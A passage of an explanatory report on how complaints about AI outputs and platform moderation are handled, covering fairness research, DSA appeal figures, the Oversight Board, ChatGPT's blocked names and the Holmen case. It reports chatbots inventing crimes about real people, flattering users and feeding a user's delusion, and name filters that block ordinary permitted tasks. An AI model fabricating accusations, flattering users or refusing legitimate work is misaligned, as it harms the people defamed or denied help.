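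Experiments on legal decisions suggest that people can be content with very little human involvement. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised it. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only narrowed for some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) found that 264 people also rated a human working with AI much like a human alone.

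A company could exploit this by having an employee approve a chatbot's rulings on complaints without reading them. People would probably think the process was fairer, although the decisions would be the same. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers may defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check, or make decisions less accurate when they intervene.

AI reviewers may also meet some of Leventhal's criteria better than people do. *Judge AI* (2026) tested language models on a case based on a real one from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Earlier researchers had given the case to judges and law students, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and how strong the relevant precedent was. The students followed precedent more than the judges did, and sympathy influenced them less. GPT-4o, now an old model, behaved more like the students.

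That kind of consistency would help unpopular complainants, but only if there is a suitable rule to apply. OpenAI's support process had no obvious category for Brooks's three-week delusion, and a reviewer who strictly followed the available categories might also have sent him to the settings page. The legal experiments also don't test a model ruling on complaints about its own answers. A reviewing model that has learned the same falsehood as the chatbot may find the complaint groundless. A language model can sort complaints and look for similar ones, but these experiments don't justify letting it reject a complaint by itself.

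*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) found that American Facebook users' judgements of a moderation decision's legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had supposedly made it. The researchers attributed the decisions at random to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries.

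### When a fair process replaces a remedy

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and legal scholar, described procedural fairness as a double-edged sword in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), because the features that show respect for people can also help an authority pacify them. A company has a reason to offer a polite employee and a careful letter instead of compensation or a retrained model, because they cost less.

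Research gives some support to the worry that a fair complaint procedure could improve a developer's reputation among complainants without making them any happier with what they got. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviews evidence that people's satisfaction with a decision depends mainly on the fairness of the result, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the fairness of the procedure. The paper is explicitly about people's perceptions of justice, not any objective definition of it.

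*High procedural fairness* describes how people's support for a decision and for the organisation behind it depends less on whether the result favours them when they consider the procedure fair. It also reports that a fair procedure can make an unfavourable result more damaging to self-esteem. Someone who loses in a fair process may conclude that they deserved to lose, whereas they could have blamed an unfair process. A courteous rejection might therefore do some harm to a person who blames themselves for believing a chatbot.

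Complaint procedures do not always satisfy people. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first experiment, appeals could not succeed and did not make participants feel more fairly treated. Most of the airline customers whom Gunarathne and colleagues surveyed had received replies and felt worse. Poor procedures and empty ones may both fail to satisfy people, so the greatest risk comes from a process that is convincing but cannot provide a remedy.

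The evidence that fair treatment changes what people do is also limited. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed research on policing and concluded that it had not established that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law. Surveys regularly find that people who think the police treat them fairly are more willing to obey the law, but people already inclined to obey may think better of the police, and officers may be more polite to people who cooperate.

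Field trials since the 1990s have had mixed results. In Australia, police officers who followed a respectful script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests got better ratings from drivers. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, drivers in the test group were less satisfied and trusted the officers less. In a later American trial, David Weisburd and colleagues gave some officers intensive training in fair treatment and sent them to randomly chosen high-crime areas in three cities. *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022) reports 14% less crime in those areas than in the comparison areas, but residents did not rate the police as significantly more fair or legitimate.

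The American trial weakens Nagin and Telep's conclusion, but it does not confirm the usual theory that fair treatment changes behaviour by changing people's opinions. The Scottish result is a reason for caution about scripts, which AI companies can produce in large numbers. A developer cannot assume from this research that a more respectful reply will stop a complainant from suing or going to the press. Developers should still treat complainants fairly, because complainants are entitled to it and because a better procedure makes mistakes easier to find.

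### People who never agreed to be judged

The older research can still be relevant to people who did not consent, since drivers do not volunteer for breath tests and defendants do not choose to be tried. But the police and the courts act under public law, and citizens can vote for people who will change it. A woman has no comparable relationship with the developer of an image generator that was used to make a fake nude image of her.

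Lind and Tyler's theory suggests that a harmed non-user would care less about the developer's courtesy than a paying user would. People value respect from an authority partly because the authority represents a group they belong to. Heather Smith, Tyler and colleagues found in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model* (1998) that how well an authority treated people affected their sense of worth more when the authority came from their own group. A paying user may feel some attachment to a chatbot or its maker, while a harmed non-user may only want the output to stop. No experiment described here recruited people harmed by an AI output, so this remains a prediction.

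Research on moderation is closer to AI complaints in one way, because it concerns private companies and automated decisions. But a moderated user has accepted the platform's terms and is accused of breaking them, whereas a company handling a complaint about an AI output is judging its own product. Thibaut and Walker's subjects gave up control over the decision to a neutral judge. Their theory gives no reason to expect people to accept a ruling from the other side in the dispute, however much evidence they can submit.

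That difference affects what a human reviewer can achieve. An employee who reads the evidence may correct an error that software missed. But the employee still works for the company and can't make it unbiased, so a complainant who disputes a refusal needs someone outside the company to review it. Job applicants in Wang and colleagues' experiment could also choose another employer, whereas someone falsely accused by a chatbot can't make everyone else switch to a different one.

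Letting complainants speak before the decision is useful even if it doesn't make them feel better, because they often know things the company doesn't, as the Munich publishers did about their own businesses. Giving reasons for the decision helps in a similar way. A complainant who learns that a reviewer tested only one wording of the question can point out others. Satisfaction surveys would miss much of this, since a harmed person may thank a company for its kind reply and find out months later that its chatbot is still repeating the accusation against them to other people.

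## What platform appeal records show

Since 2024, people in the EU have been able to challenge a social media platform's decision before an independent reviewer. Both the platforms and the reviewers publish figures, so there is a public record of disputes over posts and accounts, unlike private complaints about chatbots.

### From a platform's decision to a court

When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement covers what the platform did, the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used software to decide, and how the user can object. Someone who reported another person's post gets a decision under Article 16 instead.

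Either person can then complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20, and the platform cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, they can go to an out-of-court dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21 as independent and expert. These bodies charge users little or nothing and normally have 90 days to decide, or 180 in the most complex cases. The platform must engage with the body "in good faith" but does not have to follow its ruling.

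The user can also go to court at any stage. But Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir for *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025) that a lost post or account is usually worth too little to justify the expense.

The steps are harder to follow for people harmed by someone else's post. For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tried them between April 2024 and July 2025. Its staff reported 301 posts that its lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal, across five platforms. They followed up with 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to dispute bodies.

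On Facebook, reporting a threat under the company's own rules took five clicks, and reporting it as illegal took at least 15. HateAid warns that users who choose the shorter route may give up their rights to a receipt and a prompt decision without realising it. X's receipts had no reference number, so a user who never got a decision could not prove which post they had reported. YouTube had no internal complaint process for comments.

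### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed their own decisions in 30% of these cases, almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents these figures as proof that users are exercising their rights.

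The share may be higher now. Maynard, who blogs about the platforms' official filings, calculated that in the second half of 2025 they fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%. This excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints without disclosing the outcomes. If Google decided all of them, the combined rate would be between 28% and 56%, depending on how many it reversed.

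The Commission's count mainly reflects people defending their own posts and accounts. HateAid's staff, who wanted other people's posts taken down, succeeded less often, winning 24% of their internal complaints in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, although lawyers had vetted every post beforehand. HateAid does not claim that its sample is representative, but people defamed or threatened in a post, or harmed by an AI output, are in the same position as its staff were.

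In 2024, Facebook accepted 37.5% of HateAid's complaints and took more than seven days to decide half of them. In 2025, it accepted 6% and decided 94% within three days. Judged only by response times, its complaint handling would appear to have improved. HateAid points out that Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts in January 2025, but that change should not affect illegal posts.

HateAid also doubts that people reviewed every complaint. In 2024 TikTok processed 76% of complaints in exactly 30 minutes, and over the whole test X decided 88% within an hour. X says that humans oversee all its reviews. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people banned by mistake by Meta's software often find that AI handles their appeal too.

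### Appeals Centre Europe's 10,285 decisions

The largest set of outside rulings comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin that opened in November 2024 with a start-up grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

A user fills in a free online form, and staff check that the dispute falls within the centre's scope. They then ask the platform for the disputed content and wait up to 30 days. If the disputed post is still online, reviewers can open it through the user's link. Otherwise, if the platform doesn't supply the content, the centre may rule in the user's favour for that reason alone, which is called a *default decision*.

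When reviewers have the content, they assess whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. They don't decide whether a post broke the law.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports more than 24,000 disputes over the year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre ruled on 10,285 disputes by the end of March. It overturned the platform's decision after review in 1,714 cases, upheld it after review in 1,193, and issued 7,378 default decisions.

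| What the user wanted | Decisions | Reviewed with the content | Overturned, among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post they had reported | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Return of their own post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Return of their account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Decisions took 65 days on average, which is within the legal limit but slow for someone who depends on an account for income. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) gives a lower average of 19 days for disputes received in August 2025, but that figure covers only the disputes that the centre had settled by the end of that month.

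### Why neither 59% nor 88% is an error rate

Two overturn rates follow from the same year of decisions:

reviewed cases only: 1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

with default decisions: (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%

The 88% combines default decisions with rulings on cases the centre reviewed. A default decision shows that the platform did not produce the evidence, not whether the platform was right. Most of the defaults concerned account bans, and the centre upheld about two-thirds of the bans it could review. If the default cases had been decided in the same proportions as the reviewed cases in the same row of the table, the overall rate would have been about 47%. That figure is a guess, because the cases for which platforms supplied content may differ from the rest.

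The 59% covers only decisions that users disputed. Most people have no reason to dispute a correct decision, so wrong decisions are over-represented. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in 100 of the 20,000 wronged users and one in 7,000 of the other 980,000 go to the centre, it would receive 200 wrong decisions and 140 correct ones. It would then overturn 200 of 340 decisions, or 59%, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

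The overturn rate would also be 59% if half of the million decisions were wrong and wronged users were only about 1.4 times as likely as the others to complain. The overturn rate alone therefore can't show whether a platform is careful or careless.

A few organisations also strongly affect the result. About half of the reviewed decisions concerned reported hate speech that platforms had left up, and the centre overturned 70% of those. Without these decisions, its overall overturn rate would be about 48%. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes came from three groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, that look for hateful posts and report them in bulk. Most of their cases were good, but the results are a poor guide to how an ordinary user who files a single complaint would fare.

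Dispute counts are just as hard to interpret. The centre received 5,194 eligible disputes about Facebook and 488 about YouTube, but this does not show that YouTube makes fewer mistakes. Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, told Jahangir that these numbers depend most on how clearly each platform tells users they can appeal. A platform that hides the appeal link could therefore appear to make fewer mistakes.

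Overturn rates are more useful for finding particular faults. The centre overturned 65% of platforms' removals under their rules on restricted goods, such as medicines, and 37% of their decisions to leave up reported harassment. Such a difference gives a platform reason to check a random sample of its decisions in the weaker area, though it doesn't measure error either. Only a random sample can give the general error rate, because it includes decisions that nobody contested.

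### Why platforms did not supply the evidence

Hughes gave Jahangir two main reasons for default decisions. Sometimes the platform can't find the content, even though the user has supplied the details that the centre and the platform agreed were enough. In other cases the platform refuses to share the content, often because it thinks the law doesn't cover the dispute.

Both problems are worst for account bans. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but some platforms send the user's profile text instead, which is little help. Others argue that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeated violations, which the centre disputes. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. It can review such cases when it wants to, since it has restored accounts within hours of a journalist asking about them.

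Between November 2024 and August 2025, YouTube sent the centre nothing, and the centre ruled on only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. According to the Black Belt News Network (2025), a YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy protections YouTube required before sharing user information. YouTube also pointed to its own appeals system.

Hughes called that reply disingenuous. He told Jahangir that the centre follows EU data protection law, and that Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data-sharing agreements in far less time than the year the centre had already spent talking to YouTube. Leerssen added that large platforms had used data protection before as a reason not to cooperate with outsiders. Data protection is a legitimate concern in principle, since a disputed video may show people who never agreed to a review. But the two sides later reached an agreement, and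 YouTube began sending content after October 2025, so negotiation could remove the obstacle. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

### From a ruling to a result

A ruling helps the user only if the platform carries it out, and the best figures on this come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Unlike Appeals Centre Europe, it also considers whether a post is illegal. Eder, Russo and colleagues report its 2025 results in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of them work for User Rights and three for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but their figures still reflect poorly on it.

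User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. That rate has the same problem as the Appeals Centre's 88%. Where a platform had restricted a post and should have supplied it to User Rights, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the complainant. Where User Rights examined the legal merits, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

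User Rights measures the effect of its work in two ways:

| Measure | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post or account ended up as User Rights recommended | Nearly 90% | – | About 13% |
| The complainant got what they wanted | 69% | 53% | Under 7% |

The first measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The second counts only people who got their post or account back, or whose report led to a post being removed. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to spend an hour on a form.

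TikTok and Meta faced the same law and the same reviewer, so the gap between 69% and under 7% must come largely from what the platforms did and which disputes they attracted. Eder and colleagues do not separate these causes. Missing evidence may explain part of Meta's rate, because a platform can dismiss a default ruling on the ground that it did not assess the post itself. HateAid had a better experience with Meta at first, as Instagram carried out every ruling that User Rights made in HateAid's cases in 2024.

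The Appeals Centre has less information, because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did about its rulings. It has issued more than 1,000 rulings in the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech reported Instagram comments that compared Black players to monkeys. The centre reviewed 20 of these disputes and overturned Meta's decision every time, yet several of the comments stayed online.

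Appeals have sometimes worked for individual users. In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked the centre to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo in March 2026. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that Article 21 is "largely working as intended" for reported posts that platforms leave up, because reviewers can usually see them. But he concedes that most of the violating posts in the three groups' disputes are still online, so review has mostly not led to redress in those cases.

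The outcome also depends on which dispute body hears the case. HateAid sent 11 cases to ADROIT in Malta, which decided none, and 14 to RTR in Austria, which decided one. User Rights found the content illegal in all the HateAid cases it closed, gave detailed reasons, and got 73% of the posts taken down. Half of HateAid's 50 cases had no decision after at least 90 days. A complainant who picked the wrong body from the Commission's list could wait most of a year without a decision.

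### Settling a dispute at the start

Some disputes end without a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. If the platform changes its decision, the case closes with what User Rights calls an immediate remedy.

Immediate remedies ended 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Differences between the complainants' cases are unlikely to fully explain why platforms used the same procedure so differently. CEAH, another certified body, settled 16 of its 165 concluded cases through immediate remedies.

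Early settlement is quicker for the user, and the reviewer doesn't have to obtain the content. It also reflects somewhat poorly on the platform, which has usually rejected the same person's complaint already. Either its internal review missed something that was immediately clear on a second look, or it pays more attention to complaints that arrive through an outsider. But a settled case produces no reasoned ruling, so by settling its weakest cases, a platform could keep them from becoming published examples that other users might cite.

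### Meta's Oversight Board

Before the DSA existed, Meta set up its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020. The Board is a panel of experts from around the world who review decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. Appeals Centre Europe can't enforce its rulings, but it hears thousands of disputes, far more than the Board, which hears very few.

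The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that people sent the Board 558,235 appeals in 2024 and that it issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of these, 31 were short "summary decisions" in cases where Meta had already reversed itself after the Board asked about them. The Board chooses cases for their wider importance, so even a strong complaint is very unlikely to be chosen. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (2025) reports that a ruling can take most of a year. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much in themselves.

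The Board therefore relies on recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025) claims that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, but the annual report's breakdown does not support that figure. By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. Published information proved that Meta had carried out 60 in full and 47 in part, 34% in total. Another 89 were in progress, and for 47 more Meta said it had done the work, or already did it, but published no proof. Meta had declined, left out or reworded the rest, except for two that the breakdown does not categorize.

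At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta let users explain their posts when they appealed. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over hateful-conduct removals, and 80% of those users added an explanation. This is strong evidence that people want to state their case, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the explanations.

According to Meta's *Oversight Board cases*, the company also applies a Board ruling to "identical content with parallel context" when this is technically and operationally possible. If the Board restores a cartoon, for example, Meta may restore it for other people who shared it in a similar way. The ruling would not cover a redrawn version or the same image with a caption that changes its meaning.

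Software can also repeat a reviewer's mistake across many posts. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and software removes any match. In 2022 the Oversight Board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had added to a bank by mistake, so the software also removed other people's copies. Meta has since added a system to detect surges of wrongly removed posts.

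The Board only recently began reviewing account bans, the most common reason people go to Appeals Centre Europe. In June 2026 it expressed "due process concerns" about how Meta handles them, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). On 2 December it announced another account ban case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and pictures of Romanian fascist leaders in its profile (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

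The Oversight Board has begun to rule on posts made with AI. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Such a ruling removes the video from Facebook but puts no duty on the company whose software made it, and the politician would have to complain separately about copies on other sites.

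Meta's founding hope was that other companies would submit to the Board or build something like it. None has.

### What AI developers can use

Outside reviewers saw the content in about two-thirds of disputes over posts that were still online, but in fewer than 3% of disputes over banned accounts, where they depended on the platform to provide it. An AI developer is in a similar position to a platform that has banned an account, because the answer that hurt someone may exist only on the developer's servers. When a complaint arrives, the developer could save the disputed answer and the model version, and give the complainant a reference number that identifies both, so that reviewers don't have to search for the answer months later.

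Privacy is a bigger obstacle to outside review for a chatbot than for YouTube. When a chatbot defames someone in a stranger's conversation, the record belongs partly to the stranger, who may have discussed their health or marriage in the same chat. The developer could give a reviewer only the defamatory answer, or let the reviewer question the model directly. YouTube's year of talks with Appeals Centre Europe suggests that developers should settle such terms before the first dispute.

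Default decisions also place the burden of proof usefully, since the party that holds the records loses if it doesn't produce them. OpenAI's process for removing personal data does nearly the reverse, because the company judges accuracy from what the complainant sends. A default ruling can't establish whether a claim is true, however. If a chatbot called a man a fraudster and its developer didn't respond to his complaint, a reviewer could reasonably tell the developer to stop repeating the claim but couldn't certify that the man was honest.

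Developers can publish better figures than the platforms do. A useful set would show how many complaints the company received, examined and accepted, and in how many cases the complainant got what they asked for, with separate counts for users and harmed non-users. The 69% and 7% from User Rights are informative because they cover that last step, which OpenAI's published count of correction requests leaves out.

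The comparison is weaker for the harms that AI outputs most often cause. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about impersonation or illegal content, so neither the family of Jennifer Crecente nor the Munich publishers could have brought a similar case there. Its reviewers apply a platform's written rules to a post they can see, whereas a complaint about a chatbot's false statement depends on facts outside the text. The reviewers overturned 31% of platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation, less than half the rate for hate speech. Platforms' narrow rules on misinformation and the difficulty of deciding what is true may both help explain the low rate.

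The remedies are narrower too. A dispute body can recommend that a platform restore or remove a post, or lift a ban. These records show no reviewer awarding compensation for bad medical advice or requiring a company to retrain a model. Allan Brooks complained about weeks of conversation, so there would have been no single item to restore or remove.

The three organisations behind more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes could find hateful posts without waiting for victims to notice and complain, because the posts were public. Outside groups cannot search private chatbot conversations this way, so an appeal system for AI outputs would depend much more on harmed people noticing the harm themselves, or on the developer searching its own records for similar cases.

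## Whether a fix helps anyone but the complainant

A developer that accepts a complaint still has to decide what to change. Character.AI deleted one persona but never answered Drew Crecente's request to stop anyone from making another, so its fix covered only one web page. The *reach* of a fix is how far it extends beyond the complainant's exact case, to reworded questions, other people and later models.

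### From deleting one item to withdrawing a product

The narrowest fix is to delete an item, such as a persona's page, a generated picture or a stored conversation. This takes seconds and breaks nothing else, but it doesn't change the system that produced the item or remove copies people have saved. Deletion can also destroy evidence, which is why Crecente asked the company to keep its records. Meta extends some Oversight Board rulings to identical posts, but this would work less well for chatbots, which rarely word an answer the same way twice.

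Blocking a name with an output filter is a slightly broader fix because it works no matter who asks, but the underlying model can still produce the false claim.

A *system prompt* is written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The developer can change it within hours for everyone who uses the product. In April 2025 OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's system prompt to curb the flattery that users were mocking, shortly before withdrawing the update that had caused the flattery. But changing the system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the old behaviour can return in a long conversation. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users don't get the change.

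System prompts are also a poor way to handle individual complaints. A list of thousands of people and the false accusations against them would take up space needed for the conversation. Users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, and that would make the accusations public.

*Knowledge editing* changes a fact inside the model. Researchers typically find the layers that contribute most to an answer and calculate a small change to their parameters, so that the model outputs "nurse" instead of "fraudster". With *unlearning*, developers try to remove a fact without replacing it, by training the model further to penalise the unwanted answer and reward other answers it should keep. Both methods are much cheaper than building a new model, but they can damage other knowledge. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025),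 unlearning one simple fact disrupted even distantly related facts by around 8% in a small model.

Retraining a model's behaviour changes how it responds to a type of situation. A developer could train a chatbot to admit it knows nothing about a private person instead of inventing a biography. This would protect people who don't know they need protection. But the model might become too cautious and refuse to discuss a politician's real fraud conviction. The developer also can't promise that a particular sentence will never appear again, which may be what a defamed person most wants to hear.

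Withdrawing a product ends its useful outputs as well as its harmful ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which users had mocked for its flattery. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. People who depend on a product can complain as much as people it has harmed, so a developer can't choose a fix just by counting complaints.

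### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, the chatbot gave an error message and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result. Users soon found five more names that ChatGPT could not write.

| Name | Who he is | Likely reason for the block |
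|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained publicly about false statements |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Explained on X how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard professor | Unknown; he had not asked for a block |
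| David Faber | American news anchor | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Several people | Unclear; possibly a theatre historian whom watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant |

Most of these reasons are outsiders' inferences, which Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* collects. The best-supported one concerns Hood. Benj Edwards, an Ars Technica reporter, commented under that article that the filter dated from April 2023, after Hood and OpenAI settled their dispute. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The company soon unblocked that name but left the other five blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

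Hood benefited most clearly, because ChatGPT could no longer tell its users that he had gone to prison for bribery. But it also couldn't tell them that he had in fact been a whistleblower in the case, as TechSpot points out. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps and not the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models. A customer service chatbot built on the same model could still have repeated the bribery story.

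The block affected everyone who shared a name with one of the six men. A teacher could not have used ChatGPT to draft a school report for a pupil called David Faber, and Hood could not have used it to edit his own CV. Once OpenAI unblocked Mayer's name, ChatGPT answered that the name "could refer to several individuals", according to Entrepreneur. A filter that matches only the letters of a name can't tell those people apart. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

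Turley said he had never threatened to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him, according to TechSpot. If the company blocked his name for his benefit, it did so without asking whether he would prefer a correction.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies the ethics of technology, suggested in a New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald that legal risk might explain some of the blocks. Techdirt calls them a cheap way to avoid nuisance threats, and argues that users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them should bear the responsibility. That argument doesn't cover an employer who privately asks about a job applicant, believes the answer and publishes nothing. But Techdirt is right that the method cannot work for large numbers of people. At least five of the six men had a public role, and most people ChatGPT described falsely did not get even this crude protection.

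Blocking a name can still be justified as an emergency measure. It works at once, and someone falsely accused of bribery may prefer that the system say nothing about them rather than risk even a small chance of it repeating the accusation. A developer can reduce the damage from blocking by using software to detect and stop only the answers that link the person to the false claim.

Filters sometimes protect people who never complained. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black friends as gorillas. After one of them complained on Twitter, Google stopped the app from using the label for any picture. That spared other Black users the same insult, but Google did not show that it had fixed the fault, and in 2023 The New York Times found that the app still could not find gorillas in photos.

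### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb (2025), a data protection group in Vienna, filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian regulator that March. According to that complaint, Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply.

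By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when people asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this does not count as a correction, because the GDPR's accuracy rule covers data that a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. On this view, Holmen can't be sure the false story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

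OpenAI had taken a different position on an earlier noyb complaint, filed in April 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth. It said it could not correct the data and could only block it for certain prompts. Hamburg's data protection regulator gave some support for treating a model differently from a database when it argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the board that brings together the EU's regulators was more cautious, concluding that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous and leaving regulators to examine each model.

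Holmen's case fits neither account neatly. The model may have memorised a story and wrongly attached it to him, in which case a developer could try to make the model unlearn it. Or it may have made up a crime because news stories often mention Norwegian men in connection with crimes. Then there would be no stored sentence to delete, and the fault would be the model's tendency to invent biographies. DLN News (2025), a legal newspaper, reported that later searches for his name produced other false details but no murders, which is some evidence of such a tendency.

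In its complaint, noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data, notice to anyone who had received the output, and a fine. Fine-tuning on facts about Holmen could help him without helping the next private person ChatGPT accuses of murder. OpenAI's web search was a wider fix because it gave the model real sources about many people, though noyb considers it an incomplete remedy for Holmen. A regulator could reasonably demand accurate answers about him and a test of how often ChatGPT falsely accuses other private people of crimes.

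Holmen's GDPR complaint has one advantage over a defamation suit, because he doesn't have to show that anyone else read ChatGPT's story about him. A lawyer told Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, that Holmen might struggle to prove defamation because ChatGPT had not communicated the story to anyone else.

But the route is slow. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. The Irish regulator is leading the case, although noyb argued in its complaint that OpenAI's Dublin office employed mostly sales staff and made no real decisions about ChatGPT. The last step in noyb's log is an update from Ireland on 30 June 2025.

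The complaint about the date of birth is older and has no decision either. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed it as pending for two years and five months. Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to handle, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

Neither case has settled whether blocking or updating an answer counts as correcting the data. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since Holmen asked his question, so any order will have to cover the models in use when it is issued. Otherwise it will apply only to models that nobody can use anymore.

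### Whether edited and unlearned facts stay changed

Whether fine-tuning could give Holmen what noyb asks for is partly a technical question. Researchers usually study it by teaching a model invented facts, editing or unlearning some of them, and then asking about those facts in other ways.

Rewording the question is the easiest way to test a fix, and many fixes fail. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B, a small open model. English edits produced the new answer 75% of the time when the researchers asked the original question, but only 39% when they reworded it. A complainant who retyped the original question would therefore see the fix work much more often than users who worded it differently.

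Unlearning has similar gaps, because a model can stop giving an answer when a question is written one way but still give it when the question is written another way. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget facts about fictional authors, using questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. For one question, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001. When the same question was written in Hindi's usual script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

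Changes made in one language also often fail to carry over to others. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, edits made in Chinese scored 63% in Chinese but 20% in English. Even the 20% probably overstates the transfer, because a less effective editing method, PMET, scored about the same in English whichever language the researchers edited in. That may be roughly what a model scores without a working edit. Editing each fact in both languages worked about as well as separate edits in each. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made in English to stop harmful answers also mostly failed to transfer to other languages.

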